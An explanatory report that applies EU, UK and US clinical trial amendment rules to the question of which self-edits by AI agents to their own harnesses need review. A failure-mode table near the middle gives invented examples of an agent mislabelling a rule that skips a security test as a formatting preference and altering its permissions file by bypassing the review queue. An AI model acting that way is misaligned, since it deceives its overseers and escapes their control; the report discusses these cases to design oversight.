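# Using clinical trial amendment rules to decide which AI self-modifications need review

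## Trial protocols, agent harnesses and the problem of reviewing changes

Clinical trial amendment rules govern changes to a trial that the authorities have already approved. Some changes must wait for a fresh approval, some need only a notice, and some need only an entry in the trial's files. Developers of AI agents (AI models equipped to act on a computer as well as answer questions) face a similar problem, because an agent can rewrite parts of the software and instructions that surround its model, and some rewrites matter far more than others. No regulator has adopted a scheme for deciding which rewrites need review, but the tests that regulators in the EU, UK and US apply to trials are one possible starting point.

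### What an ethics committee approves

A clinical trial begins with a protocol. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the EU edition of the international standard for drug trials, defines a protocol as a document that describes a trial's objectives, design, methods, statistics and organisation. In practice, the protocol sets who may enrol, what dose they receive and for how long, which tests they undergo, and which outcome will count as success.

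The sponsor behind a trial protocol is the company, institution or person that takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing the trial. It can hand tasks to contractors but remains responsible for them.

Two outside bodies review the plan, a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US and an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US. The committee's job is to protect the rights, safety and welfare of the participants. Under the guideline, it should have at least five members, including one whose main interest lies outside medical science and one with no tie to the institution where the trial takes place. The sponsor may give the committee information but has no part in the decision. Only members independent of both the sponsor and the investigator, who runs the trial at a given site, may vote.

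The committee approves a specific version of the protocol, which researchers must follow and may not change without further approval. The guideline allows exceptions when participants are in immediate danger and, where national rules permit, when a change is purely logistical or administrative. It also allows quicker review of minor changes. Applying these rules requires someone to sort changes by how much they matter, though the legal tests for doing so differ between the EU, the UK and the US.

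### Why trials change after approval

Few trials end with the protocol they started with. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 publicly funded UK trials and found that researchers had changed the methods in 90 of them. There were 846 changes in total, including 42 in one trial. The largest group, 348 changes, only clarified what the protocol already meant. Among the more substantial changes, one team cut its planned sample from 600 people to 510, another added a food allergy outcome with the tests to measure it, and a third switched to a different method of assigning participants to treatments.

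Some of this is due to the passage of time. The trials in the review took an average of seven years from ethical approval to publication, and several overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. But 45% of the changes with a known date came within the first year, which Mott and colleagues attribute mainly to the start of recruitment, when people notice vague or unworkable passages. The trial researchers gave a reason for only about a quarter of the changes. Common reasons were advice from an oversight committee, the pandemic, new clinical guidance, feedback from trial sites, poor recruitment and errors.

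The evidence is mixed on how many of these changes better planning could prevent. Joshi (2023), in *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted*, interviewed 11 research staff at one English hospital trust, who described colleagues rushing the first application knowing that an amendment (a documented change to the approved trial) would have to follow. In the drug industry, Getz, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact*, gathered data on 2,188 amendments from 16 companies and classed 77% as unavoidable. An earlier study from Getz's group had classed nearly half as avoidable. Even with perfect planning, many amendments would remain, because the guideline calls for periodic checks on whether new knowledge requires a change to the trial. A protocol that could not be changed would keep exposing participants to risks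 that researchers had learned about since writing it.

### Reviewing every change, or none

Giving every change the same full review would be slow. Mott and colleagues cite figures showing that the 64 ethics committees of the UK's Health Research Authority reviewed 2,674 new studies and 7,175 substantial amendments in 2021/22. That is about 2.7 substantial amendments for every new study, and it excludes non-substantial ones.

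Joshi found through a freedom of information request that the authority handled 18,309 amendments in England and Wales in the year to March 2020, 58% of them substantial. Approval took an average of 48 days for substantial amendments and one day for the rest. If the other 7,700 or so had also taken 48 days, research teams would have waited roughly 360,000 more days in total, assuming the committees could have taken on the extra work without slowing down.

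Waiting can also reduce safety. Getz and colleagues found that an average of 260 days passed between a sponsor seeing the need for an amendment and the last approval. Trial sites worked from different versions of the same protocol for an average of 215 days, so a patient at one hospital could be following rules that another hospital had already dropped.

Letting sponsors change an approved trial without review would be fast, but it would make the approval meaningless. The FDA's *IND Application Reporting*, a guidance page for sponsors, gives examples of changes that may require an amendment, such as raising the dose, dropping a control group (the participants who provide the comparison), or removing a test that monitors safety. A sponsor that could make those changes on its own could get a cautious trial approved and then run a reckless one.

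### What an agent harness is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To get work done, it needs software that supplies it with information, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, explains that engineers call this software the harness. It includes the agent's standing instructions, tools, memory, permissions, logging and checks. Liu separates the harness from the environment, which is the files, websites and databases the agent acts on, and from the platform, which is the commercial channel through which a customer gets the agent.

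Anthropic distinguishes Claude Code, its coding agent that runs in a programmer's terminal, from the model it uses: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user types "fix the failing tests". The model requests a test run, and the harness runs the tests and returns the error messages. The model then searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and has the tests run again. At each step the harness applies the user's permission settings. In one mode it asks for approval before every file edit and shell command. In another, a separate classifier model screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. The harness also saves a copy of each file before an edit so that the user can undo it, but these copies can't reverse changes to a remote database.

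Each session starts without the previous conversation, but two kinds of file carry knowledge across. The user writes project instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the model writes notes to itself, which Anthropic calls auto memory and which are on by default in local sessions. If a user tells the agent always to use a certain package manager, the model saves that as a note. The index of these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, loads at the start of every later session. The user can read, edit or delete the notes at any time, but any review normally comes after the model has written them.

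The model reads these notes as context, and they cannot override a permission rule that the software enforces. This difference matters when sorting changes for review, because a note about package managers and a change to the permission rules both alter the harness but carry very different risks.

### Self-edits and retraining

A note of this kind is a small self-edit, a lasting change that an agent makes or proposes to its own harness without changing the model's weights. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine the model's output. The word "lasting" excludes much routine activity. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) does not count adding lines to a log, or condensing a long conversation under fixed rules, as revising the harness. Learning a reusable procedure or changing the policy for what goes into memory can count.

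Larger self-edits change tools and control logic. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model that performs the tasks also proposes bounded changes to its own harness, while the researchers hold the weights and the evaluator fixed. Other systems use a separate model to propose changes. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), this is necessary when the working model is small or specialised.

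Wei and colleagues supply a compact notation that shows how this differs from retraining. They write one run of an agent as

τ ~ Run(M, H, E)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and τ the record of what happened. Retraining replaces M. It requires access to the weights, which the customers of a commercial model usually lack. A self-edit replaces H, and the next run starts from the new version. It may involve nothing more than saving a text file.

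Harness edits are text and code, so a reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line, whereas tracing a change in behaviour to a change in weights can take further experiments. But an easy edit can have a very large effect. On a spreadsheet benchmark that Wei and colleagues report, GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, began at 30% accuracy and reached 78% with an optimised harness and a written skill file. The larger GPT-5.5 reached 76% when researchers optimised only its skill file. A reviewer who had approved the small model based on its first score would have known little about the system that ran after the changes. Liu therefore treats approval of the model separately from approval of the whole system.

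Edits can also change the parts of a harness that constrain or monitor the agent. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) divides a harness into nine dimensions, including how the system judges outcomes, the rules that stop an agent from looping or overspending, and the record of what the agent did. The team reports that its automated editor made changes in all nine.

### Four ways that sorting can fail

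Approval of a clinical trial or an AI agent covers the protocol or harness as it was described. When the protocol or harness changes, someone must decide whether the approval still holds, before anyone knows how the change will turn out.

Any rule for deciding which changes need review must have at least two categories. A substantial change must be reviewed before it takes effect, while a minor change may take effect with lighter review or with only a record. The rule can fail if a change is put in the wrong category, if a change is never classified, or if changes are assessed only one at a time. The examples in this table are invented.

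| Failure | Definition | Invented trial example | Invented agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-classification | Someone treats a substantial change as minor, so that it gets too little review | A sponsor files a new dosing schedule as a correction of wording | An agent labels a rule to skip a slow security test as a formatting preference |
| Over-classification | Someone treats a minor change as substantial, so that it uses up review for little gain | A full committee meets to consider a corrected telephone number | An engineer has to sign off every note about indentation |
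| Undeclared change | Someone puts a change into effect without submitting it for classification at all | Staff at one hospital stop doing a blood test and tell nobody | An agent alters its permissions file with a command that bypasses the review queue |
| Accumulation | Several changes, each minor alone, together amount to a substantial one | Small additions to the visit schedule end up doubling the time participants spend in hospital | Permissions that are harmless singly let an agent publish code that no person has read |

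A stricter rule reduces under-classification but increases over-classification. It catches more dangerous changes but also stops more harmless ones, which leaves reviewers less attention for the rest. Moving the threshold between minor and substantial changes does not address undeclared changes, because nobody submitted them. Finding them requires an independent check of what is running.

A rule can judge every edit correctly and still let small losses add up to a large one. Wei and colleagues consider a check that lets edit number u make the agent worse at its earlier tasks by at most ε_u. After k edits, the check guarantees only that the total loss is at most ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_k. If each edit is allowed a loss of one percentage point, twenty edits could all pass the check and together lower performance by twenty points. Wei and colleagues also describe a more everyday version, in which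 users lose track of the updates to a personal agent and temporary workarounds become standing rules.

### Why the comparison is worth testing

Applying trial rules to AI self-modifications is a proposal that needs testing. The reasons for using trials as a model are mostly practical. Trials have a written baseline, a named responsible party and decades of records.

In a clinical trial, a reviewer can compare a proposed change with the approved protocol. An agent harness consists largely of files, which could be compared in a similar way, but they show only what the harness is now. Somebody would still have to record what the approval covered. Liu recommends that institutions document which tools an agent has, which of its actions need approval and how long its records are kept, which suggests that not all of them already do. Trial records are also incomplete. Mott and colleagues found that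 fewer than half of the changes they identified appeared in the public trial registries.

The sponsor remains responsible for a trial even after handing the work to others. An agent can propose an edit and write it to disk, but it cannot answer to a regulator for the result, so a trial-style scheme would need a company or a person in the sponsor's place.

The international guideline dates from 1996 and has been revised several times since. Researchers have been counting amendments and their causes for much of that time. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* listed the reasons for changing 416 approved protocols, the most common being sample size (18%) and inclusion criteria (16%). Research on language-model agents that edit their own harnesses is only a few years old and has no comparable body of cases in which a sorting rule worked or failed.

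The most obvious reason to doubt that trial amendment rules would work for AI agents is the pace of change. Getz and colleagues found that industry protocols average 3.3 amendments over the life of a trial. People draft, submit and read every one of them. An agent that saves notes as it works could make more changes than that in an afternoon.

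## How regulators define a substantial change

Regulators in the EU, the UK and the US define a substantial change in general terms, give examples, and leave much to judgement. They can do this because people write and read every trial amendment. Their definitions overlap but differ on which effects count, how large an effect has to be, and whether a change that makes a trial safer can be substantial.

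### The EU and UK definitions

Regulation 536/2014, which governs drug trials in the EU, defines a "substantial modification" in Article 2(2)(13). The European Commission's *Clinical Trials Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 Questions & Answers* (2025), a guidance document for sponsors, quotes and explains the definition. A modification is substantial if it comes after the authorities have announced a decision on the trial and is "likely to have a substantial impact" on either the safety or rights of participants or the reliability and robustness of the data. Either kind of impact is enough.

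Because the safety criterion also covers participants' "rights", a change can be substantial without affecting anyone's health. The Commission's examples of such modifications include storing participants' personal data outside the EU, changing the future use of their biological samples and changing their compensation.

The part of the definition about data covers changes that may hurt nobody. If a sponsor replaced a well-tested pain questionnaire with a cruder one, participants would be as safe as before, but they would be taking the drug's risks for less reliable results. Similarly, an AI agent that edited its own logs might do no direct damage but still weaken the evidence people use to judge it.

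"Likely" is the hardest word in the definition, because the sponsor has to forecast the effect of a change before making it. The word could refer to whether participants will be harmed or to whether their risk will change. Suppose a new dosing schedule adds a 2% chance of serious liver injury for each participant. Under the first reading, a sponsor could call the change minor because injury is unlikely for any given participant. Under the second, the change is substantial because safety is a matter of risk, and the new schedule certainly increases that risk. The Commission does not discuss the choice between these readings. Its examples fit the second better, since they include changes to dosing without requiring the sponsor to show that harm is probable.

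The definition is also partly circular, because it explains a "substantial" modification by its "substantial" impact. The Commission and the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Application for Substantial Modifications in Clinical Trials of Medicinal Products* both restate this as a "significant" impact, and the Norwegian document adds "health" to safety and rights. Neither body gives a general figure for how large the impact must be.

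The EU is revising its clinical trial law but will probably keep the core of the definition. The proposed European Biotech Act, dated December 2025, keeps both parts of the test and the word "likely". It would change only the timing condition, so that a first decision by a single member state would be enough. Negotiators were still working on the trial provisions in June 2026, the date of the Council's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026).

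The UK uses almost the same wording in regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026. Under the government's guidance, *Clinical trials for medicines*, a "Route A" substantial modification is one likely to have a substantial impact on the safety or rights of participants, or on the "reliability or robustness" of the data. (Route B is a fixed list of substantial modifications that qualify for automatic approval by the drug regulator.) The EU text has "reliability and robustness", which could be read as requiring an impact on both, whereas under the UK wording an impact on either is enough.

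### The US test for drug trials

In the US, the FDA's test depends on how far a drug has progressed. Phase 1 trials give a new drug to people for the first time, usually to a small group. Phase 2 trials usually involve no more than several hundred people, and Phase 3 trials several hundred to several thousand, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 C.F.R. Subpart B*). In Phase 3, researchers gather the evidence on effectiveness and safety needed to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks.

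Section 312.30(b) of the same code, *Protocol amendments* (2001), requires the sponsor of a Phase 1 trial to submit an amendment for any change that significantly affects the safety of subjects. In Phases 2 and 3, the sponsor must also submit one for changes that significantly affect the scope or scientific quality of the study.

A sponsor might want to halve the number of blood samples it takes to measure how quickly the body clears a drug. In a Phase 1 trial, the sponsor need not file an amendment with the FDA if nobody uses those samples to monitor safety, although the ethics committee must still approve the change. In Phase 2, the same cut could require an amendment because it could significantly affect the trial's scientific quality. The phase would make no difference under the EU definition, because its criterion on trial data applies to every trial.

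When the FDA proposed these rules in 1983, in *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, it explained that it planned to regulate the stages of drug development differently, with safety as the main concern at the beginning. A flaw in the design of a Phase 1 trial presumably also matters less, because later trials will decide whether the drug works.

The FDA's web page for sponsors omits the distinction and describes a single test for all protocols, covering safety, scope and scientific quality. A Phase 1 sponsor who relied on the page alone would submit more amendments than the law requires, which is a mild form of over-classification.

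The test for protocol changes does not include participants' rights, even though the code lists them, along with safety, as a main concern of the FDA's review in every phase. A sponsor that changed how it stored participants' personal data might therefore not have to file an amendment with the FDA. The ethics committee would have to consider the change instead, using a different test.

### "Minor" changes in US ethics review

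Two sets of federal rules govern ethics committees in the US. One (including 45 CFR 46.110) applies to research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds. The other (including 21 CFR 56.110) applies to research that the FDA regulates. Many drug trials fall under both.

The two sections use identical wording on amendments. They let a committee use expedited review for minor changes to research it has already approved, which means the chair or an experienced member can consider the change without a full meeting. Neither section defines "minor". The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the first set of rules, acknowledged this in a 2008 letter to the National Cancer Institute, *IRB Review of Protocol and Informed Consent Changes in Cooperative Group Protocols*. OHRP concluded that committees have "significant latitude" in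 deciding what counts as minor.

The FDA and OHRP differed in their guidance on which changes are minor, according to a recommendation that HHS's advisory committee on human research protections approved in July 2011. The FDA did not consider a change minor if it increased the risk to participants, while OHRP did not consider a change minor if it would materially affect the assessment of risks and benefits.

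An extra blood test in a cancer trial is not a minor change under the FDA's approach, because the needle adds a small risk. It probably is minor under OHRP's approach, because one more blood test would hardly alter anyone's view of whether the trial's benefits justify its risks. The advisory committee warned that a change could be minor for OHRP but not for the FDA.

As worded, the two approaches can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose a trial stops offering physiotherapy that had been helping participants, without exposing them to any new danger. The FDA's approach, read literally, would class this change as minor because risk has not increased. OHRP's approach might not, because participants would face the same risks for less benefit.

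In its letter to the cancer institute, OHRP also distinguished an amendment from the finding that prompts it. The institute's trial programme had been sending out amendments after learning of new side effects, and ethics committees were unsure how to handle them. OHRP pointed out that these amendments typically lowered risk, for instance by adding safety tests or excluding vulnerable patients, even though the new side effects made the drug seem more dangerous. A committee could therefore treat such an amendment as minor and give it expedited review, but it would still have to decide whether the trial remained acceptable given the new side effect.

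The letter also gives a sense of scale, but on the separate question of when a trial must stop enrolling people while a committee considers a revised consent form. If the form puts the chance of dizziness at 10% and new data put it at 12%, enrolment can continue. OHRP described a permissible increase as no more than a few percentage points. It did not offer this as a definition of "minor", and the same increase in the chance of a fatal side effect would be much more serious.

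### The advisory committee's proposal

The advisory committee proposed that both agencies define a minor change the same way, as one that does not materially increase risk or materially decrease benefit or scientific merit.

The proposed definition would have relaxed the FDA's position, since a trivial increase in risk would no longer prevent expedited review. In some cases it would also have been stricter than OHRP's position. If a change brought a material new risk and an equally large new benefit, a committee following OHRP could argue that the overall balance was the same. Under the proposed definition, the new risk alone would require review at a full meeting. The condition on scientific merit resembles the part of the EU definition that concerns data, and would cover the cruder pain questionnaire.

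The advisory committee asked the FDA and OHRP to adopt a definition in joint guidance, so that ethics committees would have only one document to follow. It is unclear whether they did. The HHS page with the recommendation links to the committee's October 2011 letter to the health secretary, but not to any joint guidance in response.

### What the lists of examples add

Sponsors need more guidance than these definitions give, so regulators also provide examples. The EU's examples are in Annex IV of the Commission's questions and answers. The latest version identified is version 7, from January 2025. The Commission updated several other trial documents that October, but *New and updated clinical trial guidelines published in EudraLex Volume 10* (2025), a notice from the Irish regulator, the HPRA, does not list the questions and answers among them.

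The document is not legally binding, and the Commission notes that only the European Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Even so, the Norwegian agency refers sponsors to the document's list, as does the Dutch authority, CCMO, in *Types of modifications*.

The table summarises some of the entries on protocol changes. In a few cases the sponsor must notify the authorities of a non-substantial change by updating the EU's trial database.

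| Subject | Substantial | Non-substantial |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures) | Changing a primary or secondary endpoint, or finding a new way to measure the primary one | Adding or deleting an exploratory endpoint, if this has no significant effect on how the trial runs |
| Number of participants | Changing the total, unless the approved protocol provides for it | Changing the number in one country, if the total stays the same or the difference is insignificant |
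| Safety boards | Adding or removing an independent board that monitors safety or data | No example given |
| Monitoring | Reducing the number of scheduled visits, or changing a procedure in a way likely to have a significant impact on safety, burden or scientific value | Adding a procedure with no more than minimal extra risk or burden to a low-intervention trial (the sponsor must notify) |
| Duration | Lengthening the trial significantly while also extending treatment, redefining the end of the trial or changing the visits | Lengthening it by less than 10%, or by more if treatment, end and visits stay the same (the sponsor must notify of the longer extension) |

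Annex IV gives 14 examples of substantial protocol changes. Four of them only repeat the general standard for a particular subject. For example, changing who may enrol is substantial if it is likely to have a significant impact on participants or on the trial's scientific value, so the sponsor still has to judge the impact. Most of the others depend on facts that anyone can check, such as whether an independent safety board exists or how many visits the old and new schedules contain.

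The duration rule shows how a few factual conditions can largely determine whether a change is substantial. Take a trial due to last 40 months. Extending it by three months is an increase of 7.5%, which is below the 10% threshold, so the change is non-substantial under this rule. If participants also took the drug for three more months, a separate entry on the duration of treatment would apply. Extending the trial by 12 months is an increase of 30%. The sponsor then only has to notify the authorities, provided that participants receive no additional treatment, the definition of the trial's end stays the same and the visits do not change. If the extra year brings extra visits, the change is substantial.

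The UK has a similar rule without the percentage. Extending a trial is a "modification of an important detail", which requires only a notice, if the extension doesn't lengthen exposure to treatment, redefine the end of the trial or change the monitoring.

Regulators' examples can be inconsistent. Under Annex IV, "any change" in the total number of participants is substantial unless the protocol already allows for it. Yet a change in one country's numbers is non-substantial if the effect on the total is "insignificant". A sponsor that wants to recruit 105 people instead of 100, with all five extra participants in one country, can find support for either classification. The Commission also lists a new primary endpoint as a substantial modification, but elsewhere in the same document treats it as grounds for a new trial application.

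The US drug regulation has a much shorter list, but it is part of the law. Any increase in the dose, or in how long a person takes the drug, requires an amendment, whereas an increase in the number of participants requires one only if it is "significant". The list does not mention reductions, such as the cut from 600 to 510 participants in one of the UK trials that Mott and colleagues reviewed. In a Phase 2 or 3 trial, the sponsor would have to decide whether such a cut significantly affected scientific quality. Under Annex IV, the cut would be substantial unless the protocol allowed for it.

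The US advisory committee suggested 11 types of change as examples for expedited review. Some are very small, such as fixing a comma in a consent form or adding the word "approximately" to a schedule of laboratory tests. The list also includes going from 100 to 105 participants at a single site, and extending the follow-up of patients with coronary stents from 12 months to 60, as long as the follow-up remains purely observational. A drug trial in the EU that made the same extension would need a substantial modification if the extra four years involved more visits.

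The lists differ most clearly on changes that improve safety. In the EU, adding or removing an independent safety board is substantial. The FDA's examples include adding a test to improve the monitoring of side effects. But all three conditions in the US advisory committee's definition concern changes for the worse. The committee would have allowed expedited review when a sponsor dropped a research biopsy, if this made the trial safer without harming its scientific merit.

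A reasonable argument for reviewing apparent improvements is that the sponsor may be wrong to call them improvements. A new scan might catch a side effect earlier, but it could also expose participants to radiation and produce false alarms that lead to unnecessary treatment. However, review means that people whom the scan would protect have to wait for it, unless the danger is urgent.

### One amendment under every test

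Suppose a Phase 2 trial gives a new arthritis drug to 200 people for six months. The protocol calls for eight clinic visits at which staff take blood to check for liver damage. The sponsor wants to drop two of the visits and add a sleep questionnaire as an exploratory endpoint, which the researchers will not use to judge whether the drug works. Participants would complete the questionnaire at visits they already attend.

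| Test | Two fewer safety visits | New sleep questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Substantial, because Annex IV lists fewer scheduled visits | Non-substantial if it has no significant effect on how the trial runs |
| UK definition of Route A | Substantial if likely to have a substantial impact on safety or data | Probably not substantial |
| FDA drug regulation | Requires an amendment if it significantly affects safety, scope or scientific quality | Requires an amendment only if it has one of these significant effects, which is doubtful |
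| FDA approach to ethics review | Not minor if it increases risk | Minor if it adds no risk |
| OHRP approach to ethics review | Minor unless it materially affects the assessment of risks and benefits | Probably minor |
| Advisory committee's definition | Minor if it causes no material increase in risk or loss of benefit or scientific merit | Probably minor |

The tests mostly give the same result for the questionnaire. The main uncertainty is whether it changes the "scope" of the investigation under the FDA's drug regulation, since the trial would now collect information about sleep as well as arthritis. One short form is unlikely to change the scope significantly. In Phase 1, scope is not a criterion.

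A different exploratory endpoint could easily change the answer. If the researchers needed more blood samples to study a marker, the sponsor of an EU trial would have to consider the Annex IV entry on diagnostic and monitoring procedures, which includes increases in the number or volume of samples. The US advisory committee was less strict about blood draws, and its examples of minimal-risk additions include three to five draws of less than 550 ml through a catheter already in place. In both systems, the risk and burden of collecting the data matter more than whether the endpoint is called exploratory.

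The change to the visits is harder to classify. An EU sponsor can settle the question by counting them, and replacing a clinic visit with a remote one also counts as a reduction. The FDA's drug regulation lists the "dropping of a test intended to monitor safety" as an example, but a sponsor could argue that this does not apply because participants would still have the liver test, only less often. The sponsor would then have to decide whether six checks instead of eight significantly affected safety. If a nurse took the blood at participants' homes on the original dates, the FDA's example would clearly not apply, because no test would be dropped, but the change would still be a substantial modification in the EU.

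The ethics committee's answer may depend on whose guidance it follows. Two fewer blood tests mean two fewer chances to catch liver damage early, so a reviewer following FDA guidance could say the risk had increased, however slightly. A reviewer following OHRP guidance might find the overall balance of risks and benefits much the same, particularly if the drug had shown no sign of harming the liver.

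Evidence from the trial would help, but it might not settle the disagreement. Suppose 100 participants have finished and none had an abnormal result at either of the visits the sponsor wants to drop. By the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of people observed, or 3% here. About three of the 100 participants still to come could therefore have liver damage that staff would discover late. One reviewer might consider that a material risk and another might not, and none of the definitions includes a figure for deciding who is right.

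The EU's fixed rule on visits avoids this argument, but it covers harmless cuts too. If participants stopped taking the drug at week 12 and a week 24 visit for a blood test no longer served any medical purpose, dropping the visit would still be listed as a substantial modification.

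## Who classifies a change and what review follows

In the EU and the UK, the sponsor is the first to decide whether its own change is substantial under these definitions. That decision largely determines whether any outside authority sees the change before it takes effect. In the US, the sponsor decides what to file with the FDA, and the ethics committee decides whether a change needs review at a full committee meeting.

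It makes sense for the sponsor to classify a change first, because it knows the trial better than any regulator does. But the sponsor also has an incentive to call the change minor. In the UK, for example, a substantial modification requires a fee and can take weeks to approve, while a minor one is free and can take effect the same day.

### The three EU routes

The European Commission describes three routes for changes to an EU trial. The sponsor chooses between them case by case, and the Commission encourages sponsors who are in doubt to contact the authorities.

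For a substantial modification, the sponsor must submit an application and wait for the member states concerned to decide, or for tacit approval if they miss the deadline. If the authorities ask for more information, the sponsor has at most 12 days to supply it, or the application lapses. The sponsor must also give scientific reasons for the change. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, one of Germany's two drug regulators, states in *Subsequent Modifications* that the word "clarification" alone is not enough.

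An Article 81(9) update, named after a provision of the EU regulation, is for changes that the authorities need to know about but don't need to approve, such as new contact details for the sponsor. The sponsor enters the new information in the EU's trial database, the Clinical Trials Information System.

A non-substantial change, such as correcting a typing error, does not need a separate notification. The sponsor records it in the trial's files and includes it in the next application for a substantial modification. If the authorities reject that application, the documents revert to their old versions and the sponsor has to resubmit the non-substantial change with the following application.

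The same document can follow different routes depending on what has changed in it. For example, a new version of the investigator's brochure, which summarises what is known about a drug for the doctors running the trial, is a substantial modification if it changes the balance of benefit and risk. An annual update with no significant change of that kind is an Article 81(9) update. The Commission acknowledges that its database "will not be able to differentiate between" types of content change within a document, so the sponsor has to choose the correct route. If a sponsor misuses this freedom, member states are to take corrective measures, which can include requiring an application for a substantial modification.

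Those measures come after the upload, so if a sponsor filed a brochure describing a new liver risk as a routine update, doctors could keep enrolling patients until an official read the document and objected. Similarly, software that compared two versions of an AI agent's harness could show which lines had changed, but would need further analysis to show whether the change mattered.

EU member states jointly assess the part of each application that includes the protocol. A sponsor can't submit a substantial modification to that part while any state is still assessing an earlier one, so the timing depends on what the Commission calls the "slowest" state. The sponsor can wait or withdraw the earlier application. Calling a change substantial may therefore delay the next change as well, which gives sponsors a reason to combine changes or find grounds for calling one minor.

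### The four UK categories

The UK has had four categories of trial modification since 28 April 2026. Two require approval from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and an ethics committee. The government guidance, *Clinical trials for medicines*, makes the sponsor responsible for choosing the category and documenting why a substantial modification belongs in Route A or Route B.

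| Category | What it covers | What the sponsor does | When the change can take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A substantial modification | Changes likely to have a substantial impact on participants or data | Applies for approval | After a joint decision, due within 35 days |
| Route B substantial modification | A fixed list of substantial changes | Applies with the same documents and states that the change is Route B | After approval; the MHRA has 14 days, but any ethics review can take 35 |
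| Modification of an important detail | A fixed list, including new contact details for the sponsor | Notifies the authorities afterwards | At once |
| Minor modification | Everything else | Keeps a record | At once |

The 14-day and 35-day periods start when the authorities confirm that an application is complete, which can take another seven days. If the authorities do not approve a substantial modification, the sponsor has one chance to respond, within 60 days, and the authorities then decide within 10 days. An application that used every day allowed would take 112 days, more than half of which would be the sponsor's time to reply.

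Minor changes are still open to outside scrutiny. The MHRA or the ethics committee can demand the sponsor's records, and the cover letter for the next substantial modification must outline any minor changes already made, even those unrelated to it. A trial that never needs a substantial modification would not get this second check.

### How Route B works

Route B is the main new feature. *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) allow its use when any one of three conditions is met. The first covers a change that a regulator in the EU, the wider European Economic Area or the US has already approved on the basis of the same documents, except in trials that give a drug to people for the first time. The second covers seven kinds of protocol change, and the third covers certain updates to the investigator's brochure or the official product information.

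One of the seven protocol changes is to the number of planned safety contacts with participants. It qualifies only if the drug already has UK authorisation, the trial uses the drug as authorised, and the change is not a response to a new safety concern. The sponsor of the arthritis trial in the previous section wanted to drop two visits but could not use this entry because its drug was new. The entry relies mainly on facts about the drug, which are easier to check than a forecast of harm.

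A sponsor also cannot use Route B if, after "reasonable enquiries", it knows of a significant safety concern with the drug that has arisen since the trial was approved. This applies even if the change has nothing to do with the concern. For example, a sponsor that has just learned of several unexpected heart attacks can't use Route B to change the list of other medicines that participants may take, even if none of them affects the heart. This is a sensible precaution, but the MHRA has to rely on the sponsor to look for such concerns and be honest about what it finds.

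A sponsor can submit several changes together under Route B only if each one qualifies. Without this rule, a sponsor could attach a dose increase to a new statistical plan and have both approved automatically.

The first condition relies on another regulator's work, and it is weaker when that regulator is the FDA than when it is a European one. An EU sponsor receives a decision or tacit approval, but in a US drug trial the FDA need not approve the amendment. The MHRA's list of Route B changes (2026) therefore requires the sponsor to show that it submitted the amendment and that a waiting period passed without objection. The lack of objection may mean that FDA staff examined the change and found nothing wrong, but it doesn't prove that they examined it.

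### What happens when a sponsor chooses the wrong route

The law allows the MHRA to approve a Route B change based on the sponsor's statement, "without undertaking further assessment". According to the government guidance, the MHRA still checks whether each application is eligible for Route B. If an application isn't eligible, the MHRA tells the sponsor why within 14 days and moves it to Route A. The sponsor doesn't have to resubmit, but can withdraw the application for a refund.

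A sponsor that wrongly claims Route B therefore loses little time. The 35-day limit still runs from the original date, so the decision is due no later than if the sponsor had chosen Route A. Submitting a Route B change under Route A can cause a longer delay, because the MHRA may invalidate the application and the sponsor then has to start again.

These rules discourage over-classification, but they also give sponsors a reason to try Route B in doubtful cases. The eligibility check is the main protection against this. The MHRA can also fully review any Route B application and may audit how sponsors use the scheme.

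### The decision tree and the modification tool

The official flowchart, MHRA's *Decision tree for determining the correct category for a modification* (2026), begins with the legal test of whether a change is likely to have a substantial impact on participants or data. If it is, the sponsor checks the Route B list. Changes on that list go to Route B, and all others go to Route A. If a substantial impact is unlikely, the sponsor checks the list of important details, and any change not on that list is minor.

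The first version, MHRA's *Decision tree for determining the correct category for a modification* (2025), put the question about the Route B list before the question about impact. The order can change how a small change is classified. Suppose a sponsor wants to add a common antacid to the medicines that participants may take. Changes to permitted medicines are on the Route B list, so the 2025 tree would send this one to Route B. Under the 2026 tree, a sponsor that expected no substantial impact would never reach the Route B question and could treat the change as minor.

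The law seems to favour the earlier result, because it defines Route B by its list and safety exclusion, not by the size of the impact. The MHRA tells sponsors to use the tree alongside the tables in the guidance, which should lead a careful sponsor to the right answer.

Under the newer tree, a sponsor submitting a mixed application chooses the route required by the change that needs the most scrutiny, so a single Route A change puts the whole application in Route A. It is less clear which route applies when a sponsor combines a Route B change with a correction to a telephone number. Under the tree, the application would go to Route B, but the guidance, read literally, requires every change to qualify for that route.

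Sponsors of UK drug trials must also complete the Modification Tool, an Excel workbook that the Health Research Authority (HRA) introduced in HRA's *Clinical trials regulations*. IRAS's *Modification guidance*, from the UK's online research application system, explains the steps:

1. The sponsor describes the modification and the reason for it.
2. It separates the modification into as many as 10 types of change, choosing each from drop-down menus. A glossary explains the options.
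3. The sponsor, or someone it has authorised, signs a declaration.
4. The workbook produces a locked PDF, which goes into the application.

The tool also shows whether the MHRA, the ethics committee or both need to review the change. A substantial modification always goes to both.

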